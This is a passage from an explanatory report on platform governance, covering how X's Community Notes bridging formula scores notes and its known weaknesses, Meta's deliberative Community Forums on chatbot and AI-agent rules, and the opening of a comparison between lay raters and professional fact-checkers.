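The Board has been more cautious about handing decisions to users. In November 2025, Meta asked the Board which countries to leave out when expanding its version of Community Notes beyond the United States. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, the Board accepted that notes could improve discussion if they are fast and numerous enough and hard to manipulate, but warned against using them in repressive states, in some elections and during conflicts. On September 9, 2026, Meta announced tests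 in 16 Latin American countries as a step towards ending its fact-checking program there, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*.

The next day the Oversight Board (2026) credited Meta with testing before a wider launch, as the Board had advised. It also said that some of the 16 countries had the risks it had described, and that it had still not received the first report it had requested on how Meta would weigh those risks. It objected most strongly to treating notes as a substitute for fact-checking, since the people who write notes often rely on fact-checkers' work.

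## The case for weighting agreement between opposed raters

Meta is testing a Community Notes system in Latin America. Its supporters think a platform needs only separate ratings and a bridging formula to combine them, not a jury or a board. The formula is meant to give more weight to agreement between opposed raters, so that no political camp wins just by supplying more raters.

The main argument for weighting agreement between opposed raters is that it favors corrections likely to persuade. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (Peng and Grimmelmann, 2024) considers a post that denies climate change, which people on the right are more inclined to believe than people on the left. If only the right approves of a reply, the reply probably repeats the claim. If only the left approves, the reply may well be correct, but it won't change the minds of people who believe the post. A reply that both sides approve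 of probably corrects the claim in terms that believers can accept.

This argument assumes that the left approves only of replies that correct the post, which is plausible for climate change but less so where both camps have the facts wrong. It also assumes that a reply's raters resemble its readers. Raters are volunteers who care enough about such disputes to take part, so they may be harder to persuade than ordinary readers.

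Peng and Grimmelmann also like that the method leaves platforms little discretion. They compare it with the Fairness Doctrine, a 1949 rule that required American broadcasters to present contrasting views on important public issues. Regulators struggled to decide which issues were important and which opposing views deserved airtime. A platform can set its formula before any dispute arises, and it doesn't need to list the camps in advance because the formula identifies them from people's ratings.

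The method can also give a small minority more protection than a random jury does. Under a bridging formula, a minority that supplies a tenth of the ratings can block a correction it rejects if it forms one of the camps the formula detects.

### How a note gets onto a post

Twitter, now X, launched the system in January 2021 as Birdwatch. A contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a few lines of context, usually with a link to a source. In one of Peng and Grimmelmann's examples, the Biden White House posted that the country had gained 750,000 manufacturing jobs under Biden. A contributor added that this was true compared with 2021, but that the gain since 2020 was only about 150,000 because much of the rise was recovery from the pandemic. The post stayed up with the note beneath it.

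Other contributors rate each proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, contributors must have been active on X for at least six months, with a verified phone number and a clean record. New contributors can only rate notes until their "rating impact" reaches 5, when they may also write them. This score goes up when a rating matches the status that the note eventually gets and down when it doesn't. Ordinary users can request a note on a post, and if enough of them do, X alerts its most successful note writers.

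X says a note earns helpful status if "enough contributors from different points of view" rate it helpful. Until then, only contributors can see the note. Afterward, X shows it to everyone who sees the post.

Contributors, unlike jurors, choose what to judge, and those who feel most strongly about a post are the most likely to take part. That is a problem for a simple vote count. In its first year, Birdwatch showed a note if at least 84 percent of its ratings were "helpful". Yasseri and Menczer (2021), in *Can crowdsourcing rescue the social marketplace of ideas?*, found that reviewers in this period formed two clusters, agreeing with their own side and disagreeing with the other. A note could therefore reach 84 percent if most of its ratings came from one cluster.

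### The formula

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, a paper by a team at Twitter, set out the replacement. A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. For any rater and any note, the model predicts the rating as follows:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

The overall mean, μ, measures how readily contributors in general rate notes as helpful. The rater's leniency, i_u, measures how much more generous this person is than others. The note's helpfulness, i_n, measures how helpful raters find the note after allowing for everything else, and the platform uses it to decide whether to show the note.

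The last two terms are the rater's position, f_u, and the note's position, f_n, on a single scale. People who rate alike end up near each other on it. The product of the two positions raises the predicted rating when rater and note are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The scale measures whatever divides raters most, since nobody enters data on anyone's politics.

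A computer estimates all of these numbers together from the actual ratings. It starts with rough guesses, compares each predicted rating with the real one, and keeps adjusting the numbers to reduce the total squared error until the error stops falling. The position term accounts for approval that follows camp lines, so the helpfulness score reflects the approval that camp lines can't explain.

Ratings alone don't determine a note's helpfulness and position. Birdwatch notes had ten ratings each on average, and half had four or fewer. Suppose ten people at position +1 all approve of a note, the overall mean rating is 0.5, and the raters' leniency is 0. Their predicted rating should be 1, so the note's helpfulness and position must add up to 0.5. A helpfulness of 0.5 with a position of 0 would fit perfectly, but so would a helpfulness of 0 with a position of 0.5.

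To choose between such answers, the fit adds a penalty for large values. It multiplies the squares of the mean, leniency and helpfulness by 0.15, but the squares of the positions by only 0.03, so a helpfulness value is penalized five times as much as an equal position value. In the example, the best fit becomes a helpfulness of about 0.08 and a position of about 0.41, which attributes the ten approvals mostly to the camp's liking for the note. Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavier penalty because they thought showing a bad note would do more damage than missing a good one.

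A note with a helpfulness score of 0.40 or more gets the status "currently rated helpful", and the platform shows it. A note that scores −0.08 or below gets "currently rated not helpful". A note with a score in between gets "needs more ratings", and only contributors see it.

The system fits the model twice, first on notes with at least five ratings and raters with at least ten. Before the second fit, it drops raters whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than 66 percent of the time, along with people whose own notes have done badly. In the 2022 data, these filters removed roughly half of the raters and ratings. They keep out careless raters, but they would also keep out someone who is often right when most others are wrong.

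X has since added to this design without replacing it. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a second condition, that a note's position must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so a very one-sided note can't appear however high its helpfulness. According to Social Media Today, X also extended its checks for coordinated contributors and stopped counting suspiciously correlated ratings when it decides whether a note is helpful. A public comment that the Oversight Board (2025) published mentions a November 2025 pilot of a new way to combine scores, after complaints that notes appeared too slowly. X adjusts the details often, so the 2022 formula is only a guide to the core of the current system.

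### Two popular notes, one shown

Suppose two notes have 20 ratings each. The mean is 0.5, every rater has leniency 0 and a position of +1 or −1, and there is no penalty.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the +1 side | 18 of 18 | 10 of 10 |
| Helpful ratings from the −1 side | 0 of 2 | 9 of 10 |
| Overall share of helpful ratings | 90% | 95% |
| Result under the 84 percent rule | shown | shown |
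| Note's position | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0 | 0.45 |
| Result under the bridging formula | not shown | shown |

For note A, the best-fitting predictions are 1 on the +1 side and 0 on the −1 side, so 0.5 + i + f = 1 and 0.5 + i − f = 0, where i is the note's helpfulness and f its position. Solving these gives i = 0 and f = 0.5. For note B, the second equation is 0.5 + i − f = 0.9, because nine of the ten raters on that side approved, which gives i = 0.45 and f = 0.05.

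Another hundred approvals from the +1 side would not raise note A's score, because that side's average is already 1. Only raters on the −1 side can raise it, so the two who rejected the note have blocked it, at least until others on their side approve.

If the other values stay fixed and the penalty applies once per rating, restoring the penalty lowers Note B's score from 0.45 to about 0.39, just short of the threshold, while a note with unanimous approval would get about 0.43. These figures only illustrate how demanding the threshold can be, because in real data the penalty also pulls the overall mean down, which leaves more room for high scores.

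### Did the formula choose better notes?

Wojcik and colleagues tested this approach by surveying Twitter users who did not take part in Birdwatch. Some respondents saw a potentially misleading tweet alone and others saw it with a note, and both groups said whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim. Another group rated how helpful the notes were.

In the December 2021 survey, respondents who saw notes chosen by the new formula were 41 percent less likely to agree with the tweet than those who saw no note. Notes chosen by the 84 percent rule reduced agreement by 22 percent, the same as notes in general. Democrats found the formula's notes about three percentage points more helpful than the baseline notes, and Republicans about ten points more. This supports the idea that a bridging formula selects notes that both parties find helpful.

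But the team had used that same survey to choose among several algorithms, so luck probably contributed to the winner's score. In a fresh survey in April 2022, notes from the chosen formula reduced agreement by about 26 percent, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. This estimate is more trustworthy, but the survey did not compare the formula with the 84 percent rule. There is good evidence that the formula's notes inform people, but weaker evidence that they inform people much better than notes chosen by a majority.

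### What happened to the raters

Rules can also change how people behave. The platform made the switch at the end of February 2022 and told contributors through a banner in the rating interface that a majority no longer decided the outcome. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it. It covers 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors, but the contributor total counts anyone active in both periods twice.

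The same model was fitted to both periods. Before the switch, the estimated positions of raters and notes clustered around two separate peaks, one for each camp. Afterwards the peaks became less distinct month by month. Neither the average leniency of raters nor the average helpfulness of notes changed significantly.

Bertani and colleagues then mapped who had rated whose notes well or badly. Alignment measures how cleanly contributors divide into two groups that approve of their own members and disapprove of the other side, with 0 meaning no more cleanly than by chance. It fell from 0.740 to 0.649. Antagonism, the share of links between contributors that are negative, rose from 0.320 to 0.390. So contributors disapproved of one another more often, but their disapproval followed group lines less closely.

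This fits the theory that people rate more independently of their camp when loyalty to it no longer benefits them. Bertani and colleagues raise the less flattering possibility that contributors who need rating impact reject notes for obvious flaws because doing so takes less effort than checking sources. They did not test this explanation.

A before-and-after study also can't separate the effect of the new rule from other changes. The number of raters roughly doubled between the periods, from 6,155 to 12,813 before filtering. Bertani and colleagues repeated the analysis on people who rated in both periods and found the same pattern, with a larger rise in antagonism, so newcomers don't explain the whole result. But the analysis did not compare topics. Russia invaded Ukraine four days before the switch, and a change in what people were arguing about could also have weakened the old camps.

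The bridging formula gave a status to a smaller share of notes than the majority rule did, although its share grew over time. Bertani and colleagues describe this as trading coverage for broader agreement.

It is less clear whether the notes improved. The researchers drew 80 notes at random from each period and had ten paid online participants judge each one helpful or not. A note's score was the percentage who found it helpful minus the percentage who did not. Later notes averaged 28.8 and earlier ones 15.5, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). In their discussion, Bertani and colleagues nonetheless associate the switch with higher note helpfulness, a stronger claim than the test supports. They also drew the notes without regard to status, so the sample reflects what contributors wrote in each period rather than which notes each rule would have shown. Even a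 clear difference would therefore have been little evidence about whether the formula selects better notes.

### Agreement is not truth

A formula that rewards agreement will accept a false note if both camps find it convincing. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a minimum standard of accuracy. Their surveys can't rule out this problem, because they measured whether readers stopped agreeing with a tweet, and a persuasive but false note could also make readers stop agreeing.

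The usual defense is that each camp has a motive to look for errors in notes that favor the other side, so a note that both accept is likely to be sound. This works best where the two camps have opposite biases, and it offers no protection against a bias they share, such as one about a small religious group that neither knows much about.

That group may also lack the veto that the formula gives to each main camp. The model uses a single scale, and Wojcik and colleagues found that adding a second one barely improved its predictions. A minority whose concerns cut across the main political divide will have members at both ends of the scale, and the formula will treat their objections as scattered disagreement, so bridging protects the weaker of the two main camps much better than it protects other minorities.

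Researchers can separately test how often notes match the verdicts of professional fact-checkers. The objection is also weaker when there is no fact to get wrong. When the question is whether a joke between friends counts as bullying, broad agreement among people who usually disagree may be about as good a standard as anyone can offer.

### Polarizing topics

Weighting agreement between opposed raters can also keep a true note from appearing when one camp rejects it. Wojcik and colleagues warned that in an extreme case the system might identify good notes only on trivial topics, but added that it had produced good ones on contentious political and health questions.

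Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, examined all 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings up to March 2025, and data on political positions in 13 countries. They found that the single scale captures each country's main political divide well. This supports the model, but it also means that posts on that divide are the least likely to get a note.

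During the June 2026 election for mayor of Los Angeles, a false rumor spread on X that one candidate, Spencer Pratt, had received none of the 24,000 votes in one batch of ballots. According to DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, contributors wrote about fifty notes to correct it, but X showed none of them because raters could not agree on facts that anyone could check. This kind of failure is serious because, as DiResta notes, Community Notes is the centerpiece of X's plan to protect elections.

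Peng and Grimmelmann would reply that a note the other camp rejects would not have persuaded that camp anyway. But the note can still help readers who belong to neither camp or are undecided, and they probably far outnumber the raters. In the Twitter surveys, notes had about the same effect on ordinary Democrats and Republicans, which suggests that ordinary readers are easier to persuade than the volunteers who rate.

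When a bridging system shows no note, a false post stays up uncorrected. A hung jury has the same result, whereas an Oversight Board panel has to decide even when it is split. Supporters of expert panels can fairly say that platforms most need a decision in hard cases, where a bridging system is least likely to give one. Supporters of bridging can answer that half the public would distrust an expert panel in those same cases.

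Making the test easier would not clearly help. *The trust consensus paradox*, an analysis of more than a year of Community Notes data by the think tank ISD, concludes that the features that make notes trusted across the political spectrum also limit them on polarizing subjects. If X showed notes that only one camp approved, it would correct more false posts, but the notes would probably lose some of that trust.

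### Raters who block good notes

A camp that can block bad notes can also block good ones. To measure this effect, Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated ratings. They gave each simulated note a true helpfulness and position, and each simulated rater a true leniency and position, then checked whether the code published the right notes.

When 2,000 raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, the system suppressed only 1.3 percent of the helpful notes. Real contributors rate far fewer notes. With 20,000 notes and about 1.8 million ratings, spread among 10,750 raters as unevenly as on X, the system suppressed more than 40 percent of helpful notes in every condition, even though all the raters were honest. When raters differed greatly in leniency, it suppressed more than 80 percent. When the notes were highly polarized, almost 80 percent of those it published were unhelpful.

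Part of the suppression is probably intended, because the penalty pulls scores down when ratings are few and many simulated notes were only slightly better than the threshold. Anyone who shares Twitter's original preference for caution will worry less about the suppression than about the share of published notes that are unhelpful.

Truong and colleagues then added bad raters who voted down notes because they were good. Once about 12 percent of raters did this consistently, every note the system published was unhelpful. The filter against unreliable raters scores them by how well they match the consensus, and by then the bad raters had shifted the consensus enough to pass. In the simulation, 12 percent was about 1,300 raters, and they did not need to coordinate.

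These saboteurs are an extreme case because they accurately recognize good notes and reject them whichever side the notes favor. The test also used only one simulated dataset for each combination of settings. A more realistic attacker targets notes that hurt one side, and Truong and colleagues found that a group making up 5 to 20 percent of raters can suppress such notes.

There are signs of such attempts on X. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a note on a post by the account Shadow of Ezra about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. The note earned helpful status after about three hours. The account then asked its Telegram channel's more than 160,000 subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note had lost its status. Researchers at the Tow Center, a journalism institute at Columbia University, found at least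 twenty other cases in which this channel or another one did the same. They could not see who followed the instruction, and a note can lose its status for ordinary reasons as more ratings arrive, so the timing is only suggestive.

X's checks for coordinated rating may catch some of this. X says they stop suspicious ratings from helping a note reach helpful status, but that would not obviously stop a campaign to vote a good note down. Social Media Today interprets the checks as covering campaigns to vote notes up or down.

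### Raters who never talk

Supporters of juries also object that contributors never have to work out their differences. Yasseri and Menczer think a polarized crowd can produce better content than a uniform one, but only if people with opposing views have to reach a consensus. *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation is Limited* (2026) also criticizes Community Notes and its imitators for not encouraging collaboration. The bridging formula finds existing agreement but does not help two camps write a note that both could accept.

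Contributors do argue indirectly. Mohammadi and colleagues describe notes that begin with "NNN", for "note not needed", in which a contributor disputes that a post is misleading at all. A writer who wants a note to appear also has a reason to word it so that the other side can accept it.

### Who uses the method in 2026

Facebook and TikTok have adopted X's core algorithm, according to Truong and colleagues. TikTok calls its version Footnotes and reported more than 80,000 contributors by July 2025. According to Meta's *Helpful Community Notes* page, notes appear on Facebook, Instagram and Threads when contributors who normally disagree find them helpful. In the summer of 2026, Meta still offered them only in the United States, before it announced the Latin American tests.

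AI now writes some of the Community Notes on X. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a study by an American think tank, counted 31,464 notes by AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026, or 7.4 percent of all notes. People still rate these notes, and 18 percent reached helpful status, more than double the rate for notes by humans. AI writers may choose wording that both camps accept, or they may choose easier posts. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) reports that in February 2026 X began a test in which its most successful contributors can ask AI for a first draft.

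X has also tried the formula on ordinary posts, in an experiment to identify those that people with opposing views both like (Gülen, 2025, *X wants Community Notes to find good posts*). Outside researchers can follow X's work closely because the company publishes its code and ratings. Neither Meta nor TikTok gives access to its data or algorithm, so outsiders can't check how often their systems leave a good note unpublished.

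## The case for asking the public about rules: Meta's Community Forums

Community Notes raters, user juries and Oversight Board panels judge individual notes, comments and videos. Supporters of public forums think lay people should spend their time on the rules instead. The public would discuss, for example, whether a chatbot may act as someone's romantic partner, and staff and software would apply the answer to each conversation.

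One reason is that applying a rule and choosing one take different abilities. Applying a rule consistently takes familiarity with its wording, earlier decisions and the language of the post, which paid reviewers build up on the job. Choosing a rule mostly means weighing one good against another, such as frankness against the risk of giving offense, and working as a reviewer doesn't give anyone special authority to do that.

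Scale is another reason to ask the public about rules. A jury's verdict usually settles one post, so a platform can't spend much on it. A rule applies to every later case, which can justify asking several hundred people and briefing them properly. A minority that makes up 10 percent of users often has no one on a random jury of six, but would have about 40 members in a random sample of 400. If the sample talks in groups of ten, though, about a third of the groups will have no one from the minority.

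Meta asks the public about its rules through what it calls Community Forums, which began with content moderation. Meta's *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) describes pilots in five countries on what the company should do about misleading climate posts. The next forum was on bullying and harassment in the metaverse, Meta's name for shared virtual spaces, and had over 6,000 participants from 32 countries, according to Broxmeyer's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*. Forums in October 2023, October 2024 and November 2025 were about AI. Meta and its partners number the forums differently, so the date is the safest way to tell them apart.

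### How a Deliberative Poll works

The AI forums used Deliberative Polling, a method developed in the late 1980s by James Fishkin, director of Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. It surveys the same people before and after they learn about a question and debate it, whereas respondents to an ordinary poll may never have considered the question. According to Democracy Technologies, a news site that observed the October 2023 forum, organizers have used the method in more than 50 countries, and it played a role in constitutional changes in Mongolia.

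The organizers start by recruiting a sample that resembles the population, ideally at random, and giving it the first survey. In October 2023 the polling firm YouGov did this in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, using its own panels of people who have signed up to take surveys. It asked the people it interviewed whether they would join an online discussion. The organizers invited most of those who were interested and kept the rest as a control group.

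Participants in the October 2023 forum received a 50-page briefing pack on how chatbots work and what the forum would discuss. They also saw arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee vetted these materials and supplied many of the experts who later answered questions.

Participants then met by video in groups of about 8 to 12, for roughly three hours on each day of a weekend. Speakers queued for turns of up to 45 seconds. Software, rather than a human moderator, introduced each proposal, nudged people who hadn't spoken and stepped in if someone was uncivil. Near the end of each discussion, the groups wrote questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answered them in a plenary session.

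The Democracy Technologies observer saw groups sit in silence because speakers didn't realize they could give up the rest of their 45 seconds. Some participants kept their cameras off and never spoke.

Finally, everyone takes the survey again, including the control group, which has had no briefing or discussion. Participants don't have to agree on anything, unlike a jury that needs a verdict. Researchers subtract the average change in the controls' answers from the average change in the participants' answers, a calculation called difference in differences. Suppose participants' support for a proposal rises from 5.0 to 6.0 on a scale from 0 to 10, while the controls' support rises from 5.0 to 5.4, perhaps because of something in the news. The estimated effect of the forum is then 0.6 points. This assumes that participants would have changed as much as the controls without the forum.

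### October 2023: how chatbots should behave

According to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), YouGov interviewed about 16,300 people, of whom 5,476 were interested in taking part. The organizers invited 3,974 of them, and 1,545 (39 percent) took part. Another 1,108 people completed both surveys as controls. Each country deliberated separately in its own language, on an agenda of 38 proposals.

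The table shows the percentage of participants who supported eight positions from that agenda, before and after the weekend.

| Position | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant chatbot may give replies that some people find offensive | 45 → 37 | 33 → 33 | 38 → 41 | 42 → 38 |
| Any chatbot may do so if users know | 56 → 50 | 41 → 42 | 48 → 51 | 45 → 51 |
| Chatbots should be as humanlike as possible, even if users don't know | 27 → 24 | 17 → 15 | 18 → 19 | 23 → 19 |
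| Chatbots should be as humanlike as possible if users know | 53 → 63 | 53 → 58 | 46 → 62 | 47 → 52 |
| Chatbots should offer friendly companionship only, not romance | 73 → 78 | 78 → 78 | 70 → 77 | 68 → 73 |
| Users who know may use chatbots as they like, including for romance | 38 → 38 | 26 → 37 | 30 → 37 | 37 → 37 |
| A chatbot should disclose that it is a bot in every reply | 28 → 27 | 20 → 12 | 22 → 6 | 34 → 19 |
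| A chatbot should disclose this once, when users register | 37 → 43 | 47 → 49 | 39 → 45 | 30 → 39 |

People were far more willing to accept a humanlike chatbot if its users knew it was a bot. Support for constantly reminding users of this fell, but no option for how often to remind them won a majority in any country. In Spain and Germany, periodic reminders, which the table leaves out, gained the most support.

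Some of the gains come from people who had been undecided. German support for romantic use rose 11 points, but opposition stayed at 50 percent. The share who answered "don't know" fell from 13 to 5 percent, and fewer people placed themselves in the middle.

The changes look even smaller when compared with those in the control group. Chang and colleagues compared participants with controls on 36 proposals in each of four countries, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 144 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about seven. So the forum changed opinions, but in most comparisons the change was not clearly different from that among controls.

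Participants' average support for making chatbots as humanlike as possible, even if users don't know, fell significantly in all four countries, but the fall was significantly larger than the controls' only in Brazil. In Germany, support fell by 0.69 points on the 10-point scale among participants and by 0.50 among controls. Discussion had no significant effect in any country on views about offensive replies from an assistant. American controls' support for such replies fell by 0.58 points without any discussion, while participants' support moved by only 0.14.

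The significant results also call for caution. On romantic use, the estimated effect in Germany was 0.60 points, but the German participants started at 3.77, a full point below the controls, and ended at 4.31, still below them. Some of the rise may have been regression to the mean after unusually low first answers. Opposition to romantic use seems fairly stable, and the forum did not produce it.

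The clearest effect was on privacy, where the arguments seem to have influenced participants. Their support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user fell by 1.15 points more than among the controls in Brazil, 0.60 in the United States and 0.49 in Spain.

Chang and colleagues answer that an opinion people hold after a weekend of counterarguments is worth knowing, whether or not it has changed. That is reasonable, but it weakens the practical case for the method. If most answers after discussion are close to what a survey would have found, a company could learn nearly as much from a survey, at far lower cost. The forum would be more useful on the minority of questions where discussion changes people's answers, but nobody can be sure in advance which those are.

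### October 2024 and November 2025: AI agents

The next two forums dealt with AI agents, which carry out tasks for users as well as answer questions. In October 2024, 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey took part. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) reports a control group of another 1,033 people.

Participants discussed nineteen proposals, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*. They supported agents that remember a user's past behavior, but preferred that users opt in. They wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before producing anything, and to tell users when the agents are picking up on emotional cues. Help with a real-life relationship seemed more acceptable to them if the other person knew about it. They also preferred agents adapted to their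 own culture over standardized ones.

Organizers can emphasize different parts of such results. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* concludes that the public in these countries broadly supports the company's vision of personalized AI, with suitable guardrails. Stanford CDDRL puts transparency, consent and data security first, and reports that people were less comfortable with agents that complete tasks on their own without disclosing it. Both readings fit the answers, but Meta's is closer to what the company wants to sell.

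In November 2025, Stanford ran a forum for Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal with 503 people from India and the United States. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favored AI agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy or needed their approval before the final step. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

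Meta does not name any product change that followed from the results in either of its summaries, both updated in March 2026. The other companies' published reactions are no more specific. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said participants' views underscored the importance of the areas her company already focused on. The results may have influenced decisions inside these companies, but outsiders cannot tell. Stanford plans another industry-wide forum for 2026, with more companies.

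### From a rule to a verdict

Participants in these forums rated general proposals rather than individual chatbot replies. In the October 2023 survey, participants said how far they supported each proposal. They were not asked whether a particular reply was acceptable or which of two replies was better. The briefing included some examples to help people understand the proposals. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that designed the forum with Stanford and prepared its educational materials, has published an excerpt showing how one recommendation could take shape.

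The difference matters because people can agree on a rule and still disagree about what it requires. In each country, between 73 and 78 percent of participants wanted chatbots limited to "friendly companionship only". Suppose a widower who talks to a chatbot every evening signs off one night by writing that he loves it. The chatbot might reply that it loves him too, or that it cares about him and will be there tomorrow. It might instead thank him warmly and remind him that it is a program, or tell him that it can't discuss romantic feelings.

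The rule seems to exclude the first reply, though someone who tells friends that she loves them might allow it. The other three all fit the rule, and raters could rank them in six orders. A rater who worries about the man's loneliness may like the second reply best, while one who worries about his dependence on a machine may choose the third. Another may want the firm boundary in the fourth. A developer who trains a chatbot on comparisons between replies needs to know how people rank them, which the vote for the rule doesn't show.

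The rule also doesn't specify which conversations it covers. A novelist may want the chatbot to play a character's lover, and a language student may want to practice asking someone out. People who all voted for friendly companionship could easily disagree about both requests.

General rules can also conflict. After the discussions, 78 percent of Brazilian participants supported the limit to friendly companionship, while 64 percent thought users should be free to interact with chatbots in any legal way they want, so at least 42 percent supported both. The survey did not include a question about which should take priority, so its results don't settle whether a Brazilian adult may have a chatbot as a boyfriend.

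The Behavioural Insights Team analyzed a sample of the discussions and found that some participants struggled to decide what counts as "widely accepted" when a chatbot has to choose between international and local perspectives. One participant from Spain said it depended on the topic.

If the public settles only the rule, much of the power stays with whoever interprets it. Supporters can reply that all law works this way, since parliaments pass general rules and judges apply them, and voting is still worthwhile. But judges give reasons in public and higher courts can correct them, while a company trains its chatbot in private. Forums could reduce this problem by asking participants to judge a few dozen sample replies after they vote on a rule, which would show whether they understand it the same way. Other projects have instead started by asking the public to rate actual model outputs.

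A developer can use a forum's result more easily if it has an AI model compare replies using written principles, because it can add a rule the public supports to those principles. The AI model would then decide what counts as friendly in the widower's case.

### Who sets the questions

Meta's generative AI and governance teams chose the October 2023 topics together with Stanford, according to Democracy Technologies. Canning Malkin, who studies how citizens' assemblies get their agendas, told the site that agenda-setting raises the question of who ultimately has power. She and Alnemr have also described the purpose, design and outcomes of deliberative projects commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

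Participants could support AI companions that were friendly but not romantic, romance for users who know they are talking to an AI, or any lawful use. All three proposals allowed companion chatbots in some form, so someone who thinks a company shouldn't offer artificial friends had no proposal to vote for.

The organizers' main answer is outside review. In October 2023 the advisory committee vetted the briefing. In November 2025 the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology and academics from two Indian institutions checked the materials for balance and accuracy, and some of them also served as experts. Such review helps ensure that participants hear fair arguments about each proposal, but it does less to address proposals missing from the list. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that it has also run a deliberation on Colorado's law on AI systems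 that make decisions about consumers, with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. Those proposals came from a public statute, which avoids the problem of a company choosing the questions about its own products.

### Who turns up and what they read

Only about 9 percent of the people YouGov interviewed in October 2023 took part in the discussions, and all of them had already joined a survey panel. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers so that the sample matched each population on characteristics such as age, gender and education, and they describe the results as generalizable to the four countries. Weighting can't correct for unmeasured traits, such as an eagerness to spend a weekend talking about technology. About 60 percent of participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar, which seems high less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

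Chang and colleagues also checked whether participants and controls held similar opinions before the event. They mostly did in Brazil, Spain and the United States, but in Germany they differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals. Because the controls had also said they were interested in taking part, the check compares volunteers with other volunteers and can't show whether either group resembles the public.

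A better defense is that chatbot users and non-users generally held similar views, and the gaps between them tended to narrow. The exception is the United States, where users were 20 to 30 points more in favor of unrestricted use, including romance. A forum with too many chatbot users will probably overstate American support for unrestricted use, though even in this sample only 37 percent supported it.

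The briefing may also steer opinion. Most scores rose on a five-question quiz about chatbots, and all the answers were in the briefing, so participants did absorb what they read. The share who thought AI had a positive impact also rose in every country, by four to nine points, which suits a sponsor that makes chatbots. Chang and colleagues compare participants with controls on the proposals but not on this question, so the forum may not have caused the rise. The privacy result counts against a simple bias in Meta's favor, because participants became less willing to let chatbots use their conversations without telling them. The design can't separate the effect of the briefing from that of the experts or the other participants. Separating them would take further groups who only read the briefing or only talked.

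### What Meta owes the participants

Meta has never agreed to be bound by a forum. In *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023), Meta said only that the principles participants chose "could then help inform our systems". Democracy Technologies found that there was no prior agreement on follow-up and that some participants were unsure why Meta was consulting them.

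Kris Rose, Meta's head of governance insights, said doubts about the company's commitment were fair but that the commitment was "very real". Broxmeyer defends the forums by arguing that they deal in principles because the technology changes quickly, and that they are meant to inform Meta's long-term approach. She wrote that teams were reviewing the October 2023 findings to help plan future work.

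Meta has sometimes promised more than this. Before the forum on bullying, it promised to publish the results with a response and an explanation of any action it would take. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, Meta was to publish more about how it used the results after the October 2024 forum, and the lab was to call participants from every past forum to tell them what resulted from their work. Meta's March 2026 summaries of the two latest forums fall short of the first promise because they report what participants thought but not what the company did about it.

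Meta could commit before each forum to answer every majority view within a fixed time and explain any disagreement, without promising to adopt those views. It already has to answer the Oversight Board's policy recommendations by a deadline. Democracy Technologies similarly suggests agreeing on a specific response in advance. Participants would then know what the forum could achieve, and outsiders could check whether Meta had adopted a rule for its chatbot that most participants supported.

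## Do lay ratings match those of professional fact-checkers?

Two experiments from 2021 compared lay people with professional fact-checkers in judging whether news stories were false, and had opposite results. In one, a dozen people who had read only a headline and an opening sentence seemed to match the professionals. In the other, crowds who could read the whole article did not.

### Thirty-six seconds against thirty minutes

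Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, tested crowds on articles that a platform would have to check. Facebook gave them 796 links, chosen by systems that favored articles that were about civic or health topics, predicted to be false or misleading, or widely shared. The researchers dropped 299 articles whose headline and opening sentence made no factual claim, along with 34 dead links, and drew 207 at random from the rest.

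Three freelance fact-checkers, with more than 2,000 hours of combined fact-checking experience, read every article in full and researched it online for up to 30 minutes. The 1,128 lay raters, Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk, saw each article's headline and opening sentence, and half of the raters also saw the publisher's web domain. Each lay rater judged 20 articles, taking about 36 seconds per article. Both groups scored articles on seven scales, such as how accurate and how unbiased they were, and the researchers averaged the seven into one score. Both groups also categorized each article as true, misleading, false or not sure.

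The fact-checkers often disagreed. The average correlation between two fact-checkers' ratings was 0.62. All three chose the same category for 49.3 percent of the articles, and exactly two did for another 42.0 percent, so two fact-checkers picked at random would agree about 63 percent of the time.
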